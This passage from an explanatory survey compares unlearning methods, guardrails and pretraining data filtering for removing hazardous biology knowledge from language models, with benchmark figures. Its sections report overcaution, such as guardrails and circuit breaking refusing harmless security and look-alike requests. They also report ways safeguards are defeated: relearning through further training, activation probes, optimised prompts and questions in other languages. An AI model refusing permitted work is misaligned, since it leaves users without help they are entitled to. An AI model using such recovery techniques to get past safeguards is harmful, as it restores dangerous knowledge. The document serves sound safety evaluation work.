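The trained classifier seems to have done best in biology, where it nearly matched RMU on the dangerous questions and kept virology almost intact. Thaker and colleagues first trained it on the scientific papers that Li and colleagues had used for unlearning, but it could not tell hazardous questions from harmless ones. They then trained it on half of the test questions from both WMDP and MMLU. On the other half, it held the biology score to 31.7%, so it had not just memorised the questions. But different people wrote WMDP and MMLU, in different styles, so the classifier could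 have learned to recognise style rather than danger. Thaker and colleagues argue that a real service could likewise train its filter on the questions its users ask, though they are cautious about the result.

### The correction for guessing

A score of 31.2% sounds like half of 63.7%, but a model that knows nothing still gets about 25% on questions with four options. Suppose a model knows the answers to a share *k* of the questions and guesses the rest. Its accuracy *a* is then

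*a* = *k* + (1 − *k*)/4

which gives

*k* = (*a* − 0.25)/0.75

For the unprotected model, *k* is (0.637 − 0.25)/0.75, or about 52%. After RMU it is (0.312 − 0.25)/0.75, or about 8%. By this estimate, RMU removed more than four-fifths of the hazardous biology knowledge the model could show on this test. The same calculation for MMLU virology gives 37% before RMU and 1% after.

The same formula can't be used on the input filter's 47.5%, because it works only if a model either knows an answer or guesses, and this model had been told to answer wrongly. The formula would give 30%, but that would not measure what the model still knew. If the filter had caught every question and the model had always obeyed, the accuracy would be zero and *k* would be −33%.

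If the model always gave a wrong answer when told to, the filter caught about a quarter of the biology questions, since three-quarters of 63.7% is about 47.8%. If the instruction only made the model choose at random, the filter caught about 42%. Both estimates assume that the questions it caught were no harder than the rest. Either way, more than half of the biology questions reached the model unaltered, and it answered them with its full knowledge.

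Telling a model to answer wrongly can also give away information about the right answer. To avoid the right answer reliably, the model has to identify it. A user who noticed the pattern could then rule out whatever the model chose, which wouldn't work if the model chose at random.

### Shortcuts in the WMDP questions

The correction also assumes that a model without the knowledge guesses at random, but on WMDP it doesn't have to. *Deep Ignorance* found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the biology questions. The formula would convert that score into knowledge of 28% of the subject.

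The same team gave three language models only the four options, without the question, and they scored 54.67%, 51.38% and 50.12%. The more likely explanation is that the options contain clues to the answer, perhaps because the question writers put more care and detail into the correct ones. The models might instead have seen WMDP in their training data, but the best scorer's data reportedly ended in December 2023, before WMDP came out. All three models answered the same 405 of the 1,273 questions correctly, whereas three independent random guessers would all be right on about 20.

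To correct for this, the researchers made a "robust" set of the other 868 questions. They also made a version of 1,076 questions in which the model is run on each answer separately, without seeing the others. Its choice is the answer it gives the highest probability, adjusted for length. A model they trained on unfiltered data scored 73.3% on the guessable questions and 43.2% on the robust ones.

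These shortcuts make it doubtful that 25% is the right target for unlearning. The researchers also trained a model without most of the relevant biology texts, and it still scored 39.9% on the full set. If the goal is a model that behaves as if it had never learned the material, a score near 40% may be closer to that goal than RMU's 31.2%. However, these are different models, and the filtering of the training data may have missed some texts. RMU's score is also lower than the longest-answer rule's, which suggests that RMU damaged the model's ability to use clues in the options. That damage doesn't matter for preventing weapons misuse, but it means the score overstates how much knowledge RMU removed.

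The scoring method also hides whether a model would answer the question in conversation. Li and colleagues count whichever of the letters A to D has the highest probability as the model's answer, so a model that would refuse or reply with gibberish still gets a score.

### Newer guardrails on newer models

On newer models, RMU still lowered biology scores more than the simple filter did, but more elaborate guardrails outperformed it. *AegisLLM* (Cai, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) repeated the WMDP comparison on the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3. RMU reduced the biology score from 70.8% to 28.3%, while the input filter from the 2024 study reduced it only to 61.2%. A prompt reduced it to 40.5%, but also lowered the MMLU score from 63.1% to 41.0%.

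Their own system, AegisLLM, splits a guardrail's work among four roles, each of which a language model can play under its own instructions. The first role judges the request, and the second answers it if it seems safe. The third reads the request and the answer together and can send them back for a second look. The fourth handles whatever the others flag, either with a refusal or, for a multiple-choice question, with a random option. A program rewrites the first role's instructions and keeps the version that sorts sample questions best. For WMDP, the sample was 50 of its questions and 50 from MMLU.

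Cai and colleagues illustrate the system with a user who asks how to visualise the stages of a cybersecurity incident. The request passes, but the draft answer describes the "kill chain", a well-known published account of how cyberattacks unfold, and the system refuses. Cai and colleagues present the refusal as a success, but someone who trains security staff would probably call it a false refusal.

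AegisLLM scored 25.4% in biology and 58.4% on MMLU. Cai and colleagues call the biology score near-complete suppression because guessing gives 25%. But their system guesses by design on every question it flags, so a filter that flagged everything would also score 25%. The score therefore measures the share of questions flagged, which was 99.1% for biology in another of their tests. The guardrail leaves the underlying model's biology knowledge unchanged. AegisLLM also flagged 8.3% of MMLU questions, a more informative figure than the biology score. If these came from the subjects closest to WMDP, they would fill nearly five of MMLU's 57 subjects.

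Larger models were not consistently better at filtering. Qwen2.5 with 72 billion parameters wrongly flagged only 1.4% of MMLU questions, but GPT-4o caught just 49% of the cybersecurity questions before its instructions were tuned, fewer than the much smaller Llama 3. After tuning, GPT-4o caught 81.3%, still below Llama 3's 97.4%.

In *ICCU*, Pan and Wang (2026) studied a developer who gets one removal request after another. Their system groups the examples in each request by topic and has a language model write a short refusal rule for each group, after which the developer can delete the examples. The system then checks whether each user question is close to any of the groups. If it is, a language model reads the nearest rules and decides whether to refuse. On Llama 3, the system refused 96.8% of biology questions and 3.1% of MMLU questions. A simple filter modelled on the 2024 study refused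 39.5% and 14.5%. Using a newer model, Qwen3 with 14 billion parameters, did not solve the problem, as the filter refused 47.0% and 28.4%. Pan and Wang's rules still worked after 20 successive requests, although Thaker and colleagues had worried that guardrails would get worse as the list of forbidden items grew.

Both studies tested RMU on the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3, with very different results.

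| Method on Llama 3 | Biology, Cai and colleagues | MMLU, Cai and colleagues | Biology, Pan and Wang | MMLU, Pan and Wang |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 70.8% | 63.1% | 69.7% | 60.6% |
| RMU | 28.3% | 57.5% | 29.3% | 26.4% |
| The study's own guardrail | 25.4% | 58.4% | 25.6% | 60.6% |

RMU lowered the model's MMLU score by less than six points in Cai and colleagues' tests, but in Pan and Wang's it left the model barely better than random guessing on the four-choice questions. The most likely reason is that Pan and Wang applied RMU to biology, cybersecurity and chemistry in turn, and the damage accumulated. Cai and colleagues used a ready-made model whose cybersecurity score had not dropped, which suggests that its makers had unlearned only biology. Even with biology alone, though, Xiao and colleagues had measured an MMLU score of 45.5% on a Llama model. RMU's results therefore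 depend heavily on who ran it and how, and a guardrail can look excellent when compared with a badly tuned RMU model.

Pan and Wang's guardrail also scores flatteringly because of its refusals. On Qwen3 it refused 96% of the biology questions, yet its accuracy was 27.1%. If refusals counted as wrong answers, accuracy could not exceed 4%, so the scoring must treat them roughly as guesses.

Even honest users can get past a guardrail by asking in another language. Pan and Wang trained a classifier on English TOFU questions, as Thaker and colleagues had done, and it blocked every forget question in English. With 20 authors to forget, it blocked 49.2% of the same questions in French and 11.3% in Russian. Their own system, which compares questions using a multilingual model, blocked over 93% in both languages.

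Defenses can also burden honest users by making a model refuse harmless requests. Cai and colleagues compared guardrails, including AegisLLM, with circuit breaking, which trains a model to scramble its representations of harmful replies. Of a set of harmless requests that sound harmful, the circuit-breaking model refused 50.9%, AegisLLM refused 7.9%, and the unprotected Llama 3 refused 7.1%. Circuit breaking withstood attacks somewhat better. The comparison favored AegisLLM, though, because Cai and colleagues had tuned it on 50 samples from each of the two tests.

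The unlearned models in these two studies had between 7 and 14 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading models of 2026 are thought to have. Better guardrails have matched or beaten RMU on WMDP while reducing general ability less, but this result applies only to users who can see just the model's replies.

### A checklist for a fair comparison

Most of the misleading numbers above come from a few avoidable mistakes. Anyone making or reading a comparison between a filter and an unlearning method can check the following.

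1. Every method should start from the same model and use the same data, generation settings and scoring scripts, as in *Null-Space Constrained Low-Rank Adaptation for Response-Specified Large Language Model Unlearning* (2026). Even the unprotected Llama 3 scored 2.5 points higher on MMLU in one study than in the other.
2. Each method should get the same effort. *Hallucination-Guided Unlearning* (2026) matches the number of training steps, the batch size and the learning rate, and for methods such as RMU it reports the best version that still keeps enough general ability. The settings recommended in a method's original paper may suit only the model used there. For a guardrail, equal effort includes rewriting the prompt.
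3. The comparison should state what data each method needed. *Decouple to Forget* (2026) lists whether each method uses only the forget set or also a retain set or a reference model. For a filter, the list should include any test questions it saw during training or tuning.
4. Compare methods only on topics they were meant to cover. A method that never touched chemistry cannot fail at it.
5. Include trivial rivals, such as a keyword search, a filter that blocks everything and a rule that picks the longest answer. If one of them wins, the test is too easy.
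6. Report the harmless questions beside the forbidden ones, with separate scores for neighbouring subjects such as virology.
7. Count correct answers, wrong answers and refusals separately, and say how a random choice or a deliberately wrong answer enters the score.
8. Ask for the same facts in free text and in other languages.
9. Compare running costs separately. Unlearning costs computation once, while a filter uses some on every request, and *Hallucination-Guided Unlearning* keeps methods that leave the weights alone out of its main efficiency comparison for that kind of reason.

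## Checking whether the unlearned knowledge is gone

An unlearned model that scores near 25% on WMDP has failed to pick the right answers to one set of questions in one format. *K-Bench* (2026) points out that methods that change the weights assume such a test is enough to reveal any remaining knowledge. This holds only if a model always uses the knowledge it has, and a model with refusal training doesn't always do so.

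A single prompt that draws out the knowledge proves that the model still has it, but a thousand failed prompts don't show that the next one would fail too. Nobody can try every prompt, because there are far more possible 20-token prompts than particles in the known universe. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, therefore treat the worst behaviour found with prompts as a lower limit on the worst the model can do.

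Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, define what it would mean for a fact to be gone. They take a question whose answer nobody could work out, such as whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. If unlearning has removed the answer (it was 1948), the weights should look just as they would have looked had the answer been 1949, apart from the chance involved in training. Write *Y* for the answer, θ for the weights after the original training and *U* for the unlearning method. Removal then requires

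*I*(*U*(θ), *Y*) = 0

where *I* is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. Nobody can calculate this directly for a large model, so researchers try to get the answer back out and see whether they succeed.

### Five kinds of check

The checks below run roughly from weakest to strongest. A model fails a check if the unlearned knowledge comes back.

| Check | What a fail means | What a pass means |
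|---|---|---|
| Reworded questions | The method blocked particular wordings, and ordinary users may get past it by accident | The model withstands the wordings that the testers tried |
| Other languages and formats | The method changed some outputs but not the knowledge behind them | Little, if the original model was also weak in that language or format |
| Probes of internal activations | The model still computes the answer but doesn't write it | The probe could not read the answer; the weights may still hold it |
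| Harmless further training | The weights still held the knowledge, because the new text did not contain it | Ordinary adaptation is unlikely to undo the unlearning, but a determined attacker still might |
| Further training on related text | The weights still held the knowledge, or the training taught it again | The best evidence of removal, if the testers tried many training settings |

Lynch, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs*, ran nearly all these kinds of checks on Eldan and Russinovich's Harry Potter model. The model scored 77% lower than the original on the familiarity measure its makers had used. Asking in Spanish and Russian did not bring the knowledge back, but the original model also did badly in both languages, so this result is weak evidence that the knowledge is gone.

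Changing the test format made more difference. To get a high familiarity score, a model has to write text full of Harry Potter terms, which Eldan and Russinovich had trained it not to do. Lynch and colleagues asked trivia questions instead. The unlearned model scored close to the original on questions with two answer choices, and better on questions that needed a short written answer. They also trained probes to read the right answer from the model's activations. On easy questions, the probes were as accurate with the unlearned model as with the original.

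Deeb and Roger note that probes find little of the knowledge in models unlearned with RMU, although attacks can still recover it. This is to be expected, because RMU scrambles a model's activations, and probes read those activations rather than the weights.

*Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?* (2024) reworded questions about hazardous topics, sometimes as poems, and put five examples in front of them. Other researchers later called the amount of knowledge this recovered moderate. Further training on harmless data recovered much more, restoring the dangerous abilities. *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (2026) extends the prompt checks to eight kinds of attack, such as role play and false claims of authority, and adds questions in other languages.

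### Testing with independent facts

When Lynch and colleagues trained the unlearned Harry Potter model on 8,000 sentences from the first three books, its familiarity score rose close to the original model's. Those sentences were about a tenth of the whole series, so the model may have learned the material again instead of recovering knowledge it still had.

Deeb and Roger designed a test of whether unlearning removed knowledge from a model or only made the model less likely to reveal it. Suppose a company has made a model unlearn the phone numbers of 100 members of Susan's club. A tester trains the model on 80 of the numbers. Repeating those 80 would prove nothing, since the model has just been trained on them, so the tester asks for the other 20. One member's number gives no clue to another's, so if the model gives the right numbers, it must have kept them through the unlearning. The further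 training only made it more likely to reveal them.

In their experiments, Deeb and Roger split each set of questions into five parts of 157. They applied unlearning to all five, then trained the model on four and tested it on the fifth. The facts had to be independent of one another, such as the year Juan Carlos I became King of Spain and the year Pac-Man came out. To get independent questions from WMDP, they removed near-duplicates and questions that tested a skill, leaving 785 of 3,260. They used plain sentences for the unlearning and multiple-choice questions for the further training and the test.

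They measured the result as a recovery rate:

recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model on the fifth part ÷ accuracy of the original model on the fifth part

Both models get the same further training before the test, so that a general gain from practising on multiple-choice questions isn't mistaken for recovered knowledge.

Deeb and Roger tested RMU, gradient ascent with a retain term, and training on wrong answers, all on the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3. For facts from the model's original training, the unlearned models always recovered more than 88% of the accuracy that the original model had after the same further training. The abstract instead describes this as 88% of the accuracy before unlearning.

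Recovery rates include lucky guesses, so they overstate how much knowledge returned. For example, if the original model scored 60%, a recovery rate of 88% would mean a score of 52.8%. With the correction for guessing used earlier for WMDP, about 79% of the knowledge would have come back.

Further training brought back much of the model's accuracy on the unlearned dates even after stronger unlearning. RMU was set so strong in this test that accuracy on questions the model should still have been able to answer fell to 25%, the level of guessing.

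### Whether further training teaches the material again

One objection to relearning tests is that a model trained on hazardous text will learn from it, whether or not its weights held that knowledge before. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) show this in *Preemptive LLM Unlearning Against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing*. They applied unlearning methods to a small model that had never seen 20 of TOFU's fictitious authors, then trained it on eight facts about each one. This training raised a measure of how readily the model reproduced those facts from 0.112 to 0.326 when the unlearning method was NPO, and from 0.032 to 0.257 when it was RMU. The whole gain was new learning, because the model had no knowledge of these authors to recover.

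Deeb and Roger answer the objection with a control. They made up names and random birth years, trained a model that had never seen them on four-fifths of the birth years, and tested it on the rest. Its best score was 31.2%, not far above guessing, so learning some of the birth years had hardly helped with the others. When training an unlearned model on some facts brings back others that are independent of them, the model must therefore have kept those facts.

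The control covers only the invented birthdays. For the other question sets, the argument depends on how independent the facts are. On WMDP, a model could also learn to choose the longest answer from the four parts used for further training, which may explain some of the recovery. The questions about dates are better evidence because their answers are years, which are all the same length.

Unlearning worked better on the birthdays, which the researchers had taught the model in a separate round of training. The recovery rate was still high after RMU but below 35% after gradient ascent and after training on wrong answers. Guessing alone would give a rate of at least 25%, so very little had come back. In an earlier version of the paper, the information did return, but a few names had appeared twice with different birthdays. Deeb and Roger removed the duplicates after a reviewer asked about them,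 and the result changed.

Deeb and Roger suspect that knowledge from a short extra round of training is superficial and easier to remove, which is another reason not to rely on TOFU. They recommend testing unlearning on what a model learned in its original training.

They also tried their test on a model that they knew still contained the facts it was meant to unlearn. They taught it birthdays by changing only the first half of its layers, then ran unlearning on only the second half, which left the first half intact. Unlearning lowered its accuracy to 35%, and the test brought it back to 83%.

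Even so, a model could pass the test and still contain the knowledge, for instance if unlearning had hidden each fact in a different part of the weights. The test is also of little use for skills such as programming, because nobody can divide a skill into independent facts.

### Unlearning compared with refusal training

Refusal training leaves knowledge in the weights by design, so it is a useful baseline for methods intended to remove it. *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Łucki, Wei and colleagues, 2024) compared RMU and NPO with a version of the same model, Zephyr-7B, trained to refuse questions about the hazardous material. The table gives accuracy on WMDP's biology questions, where the unprotected model scored 64.4%.

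| What the researchers did | RMU | NPO | Refusal training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked the ordinary questions | 29.9% | 29.5% | 27.9% |
| Read the answer from the activations | 31.8% | 38.6% | 48.2% |
| Removed certain directions from the activations | 64.7% | 45.1% | 50.7% |
| Put specially optimised text before the question | 53.9% | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Deleted a small share of the weights | 54.0% | 40.4% | 50.4% |
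| Trained further on five hazardous examples | 62.4% | 47.4% | 57.3% |
| Trained further on ten harmless examples | 61.6% | 52.7% | 57.0% |

The third and fifth rows are hard to explain as new learning, because the researchers removed something from the model instead of teaching it. Łucki and colleagues call the ten examples in the bottom row unrelated, but they came from the retain set, which can include ordinary biology. They did not, however, contain the hazardous knowledge.

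In five of the six attacks, the RMU model recovered more knowledge than the model with refusal training, and one of those attacks returned it to its original level. Łucki and colleagues conclude that existing unlearning methods, like safety training, obscure knowledge instead of erasing it. NPO did better than refusal training against every attack, and the researchers see signs of deeper unlearning in it. However, it also lowered the MMLU score from 58.1% to 52.1%, and all three models recovered completely after training on 1,000 harmless examples.

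The result for optimised text also shows that a test can easily make a defence look stronger than it is. Earlier studies had reported that this attack did not work on RMU, but Łucki and colleagues found that RMU's noise interferes with the standard search for such text, and a search adapted to RMU succeeded. They add that a model can regain its multiple-choice score without regaining the ability to hold a conversation, so 53.9% overstates what an attacker could use.

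### More methods and more training settings

Che and colleagues widened the comparison to eight methods and 65 models, all versions of Llama 3 with eight billion parameters. They tried five attacks that use only prompts and six that tamper with the model. The table shows WMDP biology scores for the best version of some of the methods.

| Method | After unlearning | After the best prompt attack | After the best tampering attack | Conversation (out of 10) |
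|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 70% | 75% | 71% | 7.8 |
| Gradient ascent with a retain term | 25% | 27% | 67% | 1.3 |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% | 6.8 |
| Circuit breaking, applied to biology | 26% | 28% | 66% | 7.6 |
| TAR, designed to resist tampering | 28% | 29% | 36% | 1.2 |

Circuit breaking was the best method overall at lowering the score while keeping the model useful, but tampering restored nearly all of it. Further training took at most 16 steps and 128 examples, and for six of the eight methods, a single step raised the score by more than 25 points. Only TAR resisted tampering, but the model's conversation score shows that TAR had ruined it.

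TAR's resistance also depended on how the testers trained the model. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, varied the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. At the lowest rate, a TAR model still scored only 30.7% on WMDP biology after 510 steps. At each of the higher rates, it passed 60% within about 130 steps on average. None of the nine published unlearning methods they tested withstood further training once they varied the rate. At the highest rate, every method's model passed 60% in 20 to 66 steps on average.

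This experiment does not show how much of that was recovery rather than new learning. The unprotected model started at 48.2% and also needed further training to pass 60%, so the training must have taught something, whether biology or how to take the test. The speed is more informative, since a model trained without most of the dangerous texts needed 126 steps at the same rate. The difference between recovery and new learning should matter to a developer who claims to have removed the knowledge, even though it doesn't matter to an attacker.

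### Methods built to resist relearning

Several groups have tried to make unlearning last. One method, RepNoise (2024), adds noise to the model's representations of harmful material. Deeb and Roger tried many training settings on a RepNoise model that the method's developers supplied, and it did as well as the original model after the same training.

Xiao and colleagues started from their finding that unlearning mostly changes activations along a few dominant directions, which relearning quickly reverses. Under simplifying assumptions, they derive how much of the change along a direction *k* comes back:

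recovered share ≈ 1 − exp(−*c* · σₖ² · *T*)

Here σₖ² is the variance of the activations along the direction, *T* is the number of relearning steps and *c* is a constant. Suppose *c* · *T* is 3. Along a dominant direction with a variance of 1, about 95% of the change comes back. Along a direction with a variance of 0.01, about 3% comes back, and the attacker would need 100 times as many steps to reach 95%.

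They therefore remove the dominant directions from the activations before calculating the unlearning loss, so that training has to act on the minor ones. They combined this with a 2025 method by Sondej and Yang, which removes dominant directions from the gradient instead, and ran Deeb and Roger's test on WMDP's cybersecurity questions. The original model scored 57.6%. A method resembling circuit breaking lowered the score to 27.3%, but further training brought it back up to 55.8%. With Sondej and Yang's addition, the score after further training was 37.2%, and with both additions it was 31.6%. The MMLU score fell only from 65.1% to 64.7%.

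This is the most promising result so far, but most of the improvement came from the 2025 method. The newer one by itself lowered the score after further training only from 55.8% to 52.0%. In biology, Sondej and Yang's addition to RMU lowered that score only from 49.8% to 47.6%. The researchers tested their own method, and Rosati and colleagues did not include it in their comparison.

Rosati and colleagues proposed a different defence, SpecDef, which makes further training break the model. The principle can be seen in a toy model that multiplies its input by two weights, *a* and *b*. If both are 1, the output equals the input. If *a* is 1,000 and *b* is 0.001, the output is the same, but adding 0.001 to *b* now doubles it. SpecDef does something similar to a few layers, so the model answers as before but ordinary training steps disrupt it.

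Rosati and colleagues applied SpecDef to a model that had already undergone unlearning. At a high enough setting, every attempt at further training wrecked the model before it relearned the biology. SpecDef itself changed general test scores by no more than a point. But they prove that an attacker who understands this kind of defence can undo it, though the model grows in proportion to how much of the defence the attacker wants to reverse. They recommend SpecDef against accidental misuse rather than determined attackers. SpecDef slows training on any subject, so it also hinders people adapting an open-weight model for harmless work.

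In September 2026, Li, Wang and colleagues published gradient sealing, a method meant to stop a model from learning forbidden material as well as from recovering it. Many units in a language model hardly respond to changes in their input when it is strongly negative, so little of the training signal gets through them. Gradient sealing identifies the units the model would use to learn the topic and pushes their inputs into that range. In the group's own tests on WMDP and TOFU, it resisted later training better than existing unlearning methods. The history of TAR and RepNoise is a reason to wait for tests by others.

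### What a failed check means for each kind of access

For an ordinary user of a hosted model, the checks that matter are those that use reworded questions, other languages and other formats. A model that fails them will sometimes reveal the material to people who weren't trying to get it. Failing a relearning check makes no difference to these users.

Users of a hosted model usually can't retrain it either, but a model that fails a relearning check still contains knowledge that a clever prompt might find. In tests by Che and colleagues, prompts recovered only a few points from most unlearning methods. Łucki and colleagues recovered much more from RMU with optimised text, although they had the model's weights to help them find that text. On 64 of the 65 models, the better of two training attacks recovered at least as much as the best of five prompt attacks. It also matched or beat a private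 prompt attack from the UK's AI Security Institute on 60 of them. Relearning tests are therefore useful even for models that nobody will download. A developer can use the score after further training as a cautious estimate of what prompts might eventually recover, though not as a guaranteed maximum.

If a service lets customers train the model, it is enough cause for concern that training on harmless text can bring back the unlearned knowledge. The provider should test each customer's version after training, as well as the original model.

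Someone who holds the weights can use every method above, so a failure on any one check matters. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that people have already trained thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards. They accept that enough further training will undo any safeguard, and that the practical aim is to make that training burdensome. A developer who plans to publish a model should therefore measure how much data and training it takes to bring the knowledge back, and compare this with how much it takes to teach the same knowledge to a model that never had it. For the unlearning methods Che and colleagues tested that didn't ruin the model, bringing the knowledge back took no more than 16 training steps.

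## Training without the material, and what the model can still do when given it

A little further training can bring unlearned knowledge back, so a developer may prefer to keep the material out of the model from the start. Filtering the data before the first training run has the same effect as retraining from scratch without the material, so it shows roughly the most that removal can achieve.

One of the largest public tests is *Deep Ignorance*, which the research group EleutherAI and the UK's AI Security Institute published in August 2025. The team trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each. The first 500 billion were web pages, and the last 50 billion included more scientific papers, encyclopedia articles and questions with answers. The team trained one model on unfiltered text and the others on the same amount of text without most of the documents on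 dangerous biology.

### A keyword list and a classifier

The first stage of the filter was a keyword list. The team had a language model read about 15,000 of the papers in WMDP's biology forget set and pick out technical terms that rarely appear in ordinary writing. After a second pass to drop irrelevant terms, 6,178 remained. The filter flagged any document that contained two or more of them. Nearly 92% of the web pages were not flagged and went straight into the training data.

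In the second stage, a classifier trained on about 198,000 labelled documents read the documents that the first stage had flagged. Nearly all the expert-labelled examples were scientific papers, but the same knowledge can appear on the web in a lecture or an exam, so the team also had a language model rewrite papers in those forms.

The **strong filter** skipped the classifier and removed everything the keyword list flagged, 8.42% of the web pages. The **weak filter** treated the web pages the same way but used the classifier on the last 50 billion tokens, where it removed 4.96% of documents, compared with 9.36% for the strong filter. Using both stages on all the data required the most computation, equal to 0.83% of that used to train the model.

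A simple filter also discards harmless text. In a test on labelled documents, the keyword list caught 98% of those on dangerous biology, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were on that subject. The list included Taq DNA polymerase, an enzyme found in ordinary biology laboratories. Harmless text probably made up an even larger share of what the list flagged in the real data. When the team removed only web pages that the classifier scored above 0.5, they lost 0.94% of the pages, about a ninth of what the list alone removed.

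### What the filtered models knew

The table compares the unfiltered model with the two filtered ones. The second and third rows use the team's two harder-to-guess versions of WMDP.

| Test | No filter | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology, all questions | 52.8% | 39.9% | 41.2% |
| WMDP biology, without the guessable questions | 43.2% | 34.7% | 33.9% |
| WMDP biology, each answer scored separately | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% |
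| MMLU | 44.9% | 43.2% | 44.8% |
| Everyday physical reasoning (PIQA) | 76.4% | 75.7% | 76.9% |
| Predicting the last word of a passage (LAMBADA) | 47.1% | 47.3% | 54.1% |
| Common sense (HellaSwag) | 55.8% | 55.9% | 55.8% |

When the models couldn't compare the answer options, the filtered ones scored about as well as random guessing. Filtering hardly changed general ability. The weakly filtered model's seven-point gain on LAMBADA is hard to explain by the missing biology, and suggests that separately trained models can differ by several points regardless of filtering.

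Filtering might have lowered the WMDP scores by removing practice material for multiple-choice tests rather than biology knowledge. To check this, the team trained an unfiltered and a filtered model on almost 99,000 more multiple-choice documents. Both gained about two points on the harder questions, so the gap between them stayed the same.

These models were weak, so the results don't show what a much more capable model could work out from the text left after filtering. The team stopped training once the unfiltered model passed 50% on WMDP, to save money for the filtering experiments.

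### Ten thousand steps of further training

Filtering did no better than circuit breaking on ordinary multiple-choice questions, but the filtered models resisted tampering better than any of the models protected after training. The team tampered with each model by training it twice on the whole WMDP biology forget set of 24,453 papers. This took about 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens, whereas earlier defences had failed within several hundred steps or fewer.

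The team then repeated the procedure with harmless Wikipedia text. The filtered models' scores on dangerous biology did not change, because the new text taught them none of that biology. Circuit breaking, which leaves the biology in the weights, quickly stopped working.

Resistance to 10,000 training steps is weaker protection than it sounds, because the attack took only 17 hours on two graphics processors, or about 34 processor-hours, while training one model had taken more than 15,000. The team concede that anyone able to run a hundred steps can run thousands. They think the real obstacle is finding good text to train on, and they point out that WMDP's data and questions cost over $200,000 to make. That figure is a doubtful guide, since it includes the experts who wrote the questions, and the papers came from PubMed, a public database. Text on the truly dangerous procedures would be harder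 to get, but nobody has measured how much harder.

The team also tried to make the filtered models more resistant by teaching them false biology. A language model rewrote the forget set twice, once with errors a layperson wouldn't notice and once with glaring ones. Training on the false papers slightly slowed relearning but often raised the models' WMDP scores. The team suspect that even wrong papers made the models familiar enough with the subject to exploit clues in the questions.

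### Topics that filtering does not cover so well

Filtering seems to work for knowledge that comes from a small share of documents, but it has done worse with general habits such as toxic language. Two other groups found that, after safety training, models trained on filtered data were sometimes easier to attack than models trained on unfiltered data. The explanation in *Deep Ignorance* is that a model needs precise facts to describe a laboratory method, whereas it can be rude without special knowledge and may need to have seen rudeness to recognise it.

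Knowledge is not always easy to filter either. Casper and colleagues, who include both lead researchers of *Deep Ignorance*, cite a case in which filtering had little effect on gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model, and another in which it failed on narrower scientific topics. Developers often don't publish how much they filtered, so it is hard to tell whether the method failed or was poorly carried out. It is also unclear whether filtering suits cybersecurity, because the same texts teach attack and defence.

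Developers of models that process genetic sequences instead of text also filter their training data. According to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), Evo 2's developers left out the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other eukaryotes, and ESM3-open's developers left out a large set of viral proteins. That study was the first to measure how well such filtering holds up under further training in these models.

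### Removing words instead of documents

If a long article on farming contains one paragraph about a disease, a document filter has to keep or remove the whole article. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed only the tokens on the unwanted subject. They used medicine as a harmless substitute for a dangerous topic, and wanted to keep biology, the subject closest to medicine.

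Labelling single tokens is difficult, since "virus" may refer to an illness or a computer program. Rathi and Radford used an existing tool that breaks a language model's activations into thousands of features, many with a recognisable meaning, and found 600 that concerned medicine. They counted a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two of these features, or if it activated one and stood next to a medical token. They then used these labels to train a smaller classifier, which processed text in both directions and took less compute to run, and ran it over the training data.

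They then tried two ways of using the labels. In one, the model read the medical tokens but did not learn to predict them. In the other, a placeholder replaced each medical token, so the model never saw it. The second method breaks up sentences but hides more from the model.

Rathi and Radford measured how much the models had lost by estimating how much computation an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text equally badly. For their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, this was one 7,000th of the computation actually used if they had hidden medical tokens, and about one 30th if they had removed whole documents. The models scored near the level of guessing on two medical exams but did about as well as unfiltered models on science and other subjects, with a slight loss in biology. In answer to an open question, one model wrote that bone cysts were "a type of bacteria".

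Both kinds of filter became more effective as the models grew from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. Rathi and Radford warn that this trend might reverse in much larger models, which could learn a subject from the few passages the filters miss. They recommend testing models with more than seven billion parameters.

Rathi and Radford found that a model trained without material on a subject can still learn to refuse questions about it, but the result depended on how the material was removed. They trained their models to refuse medical questions and answer others. The model trained without medical tokens refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more of the other questions. The model trained without medical documents refused other questions almost as often as medical ones.

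### Confining a topic to weights that can go

Every filter mislabels some data, and a model learns from whatever the filter misses. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, tried to limit the effect of these mistakes by letting the model learn the topic only in a small group of weights that they could switch off afterwards.

Write θ_F for the reserved weights and θ_R for all the others. They sorted the training data into three groups. For text that a classifier had confidently labelled as the unwanted topic, training changed only the reserved weights:

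change to (θ_F, θ_R) = (ordinary update, 0)

On text confidently labelled as harmless, the model made its predictions with the weights θ_F set to zero, so that it learned to work without them. Training proceeded as usual on the remaining text. After training, Shilov and colleagues set θ_F to zero permanently.

The method is most useful for unlabelled text. Once the reserved weights have begun to specialise, unlabelled examples of the unwanted topic mostly change those same weights, although the training procedure doesn't require this. Shilov and colleagues measured this with children's stories in English and Spanish, treating Spanish as the topic to remove. In one run with 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens, the finished model performed about as well in Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, less than 1% as many. This share, a measure of leakage, fell as the models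 grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters.

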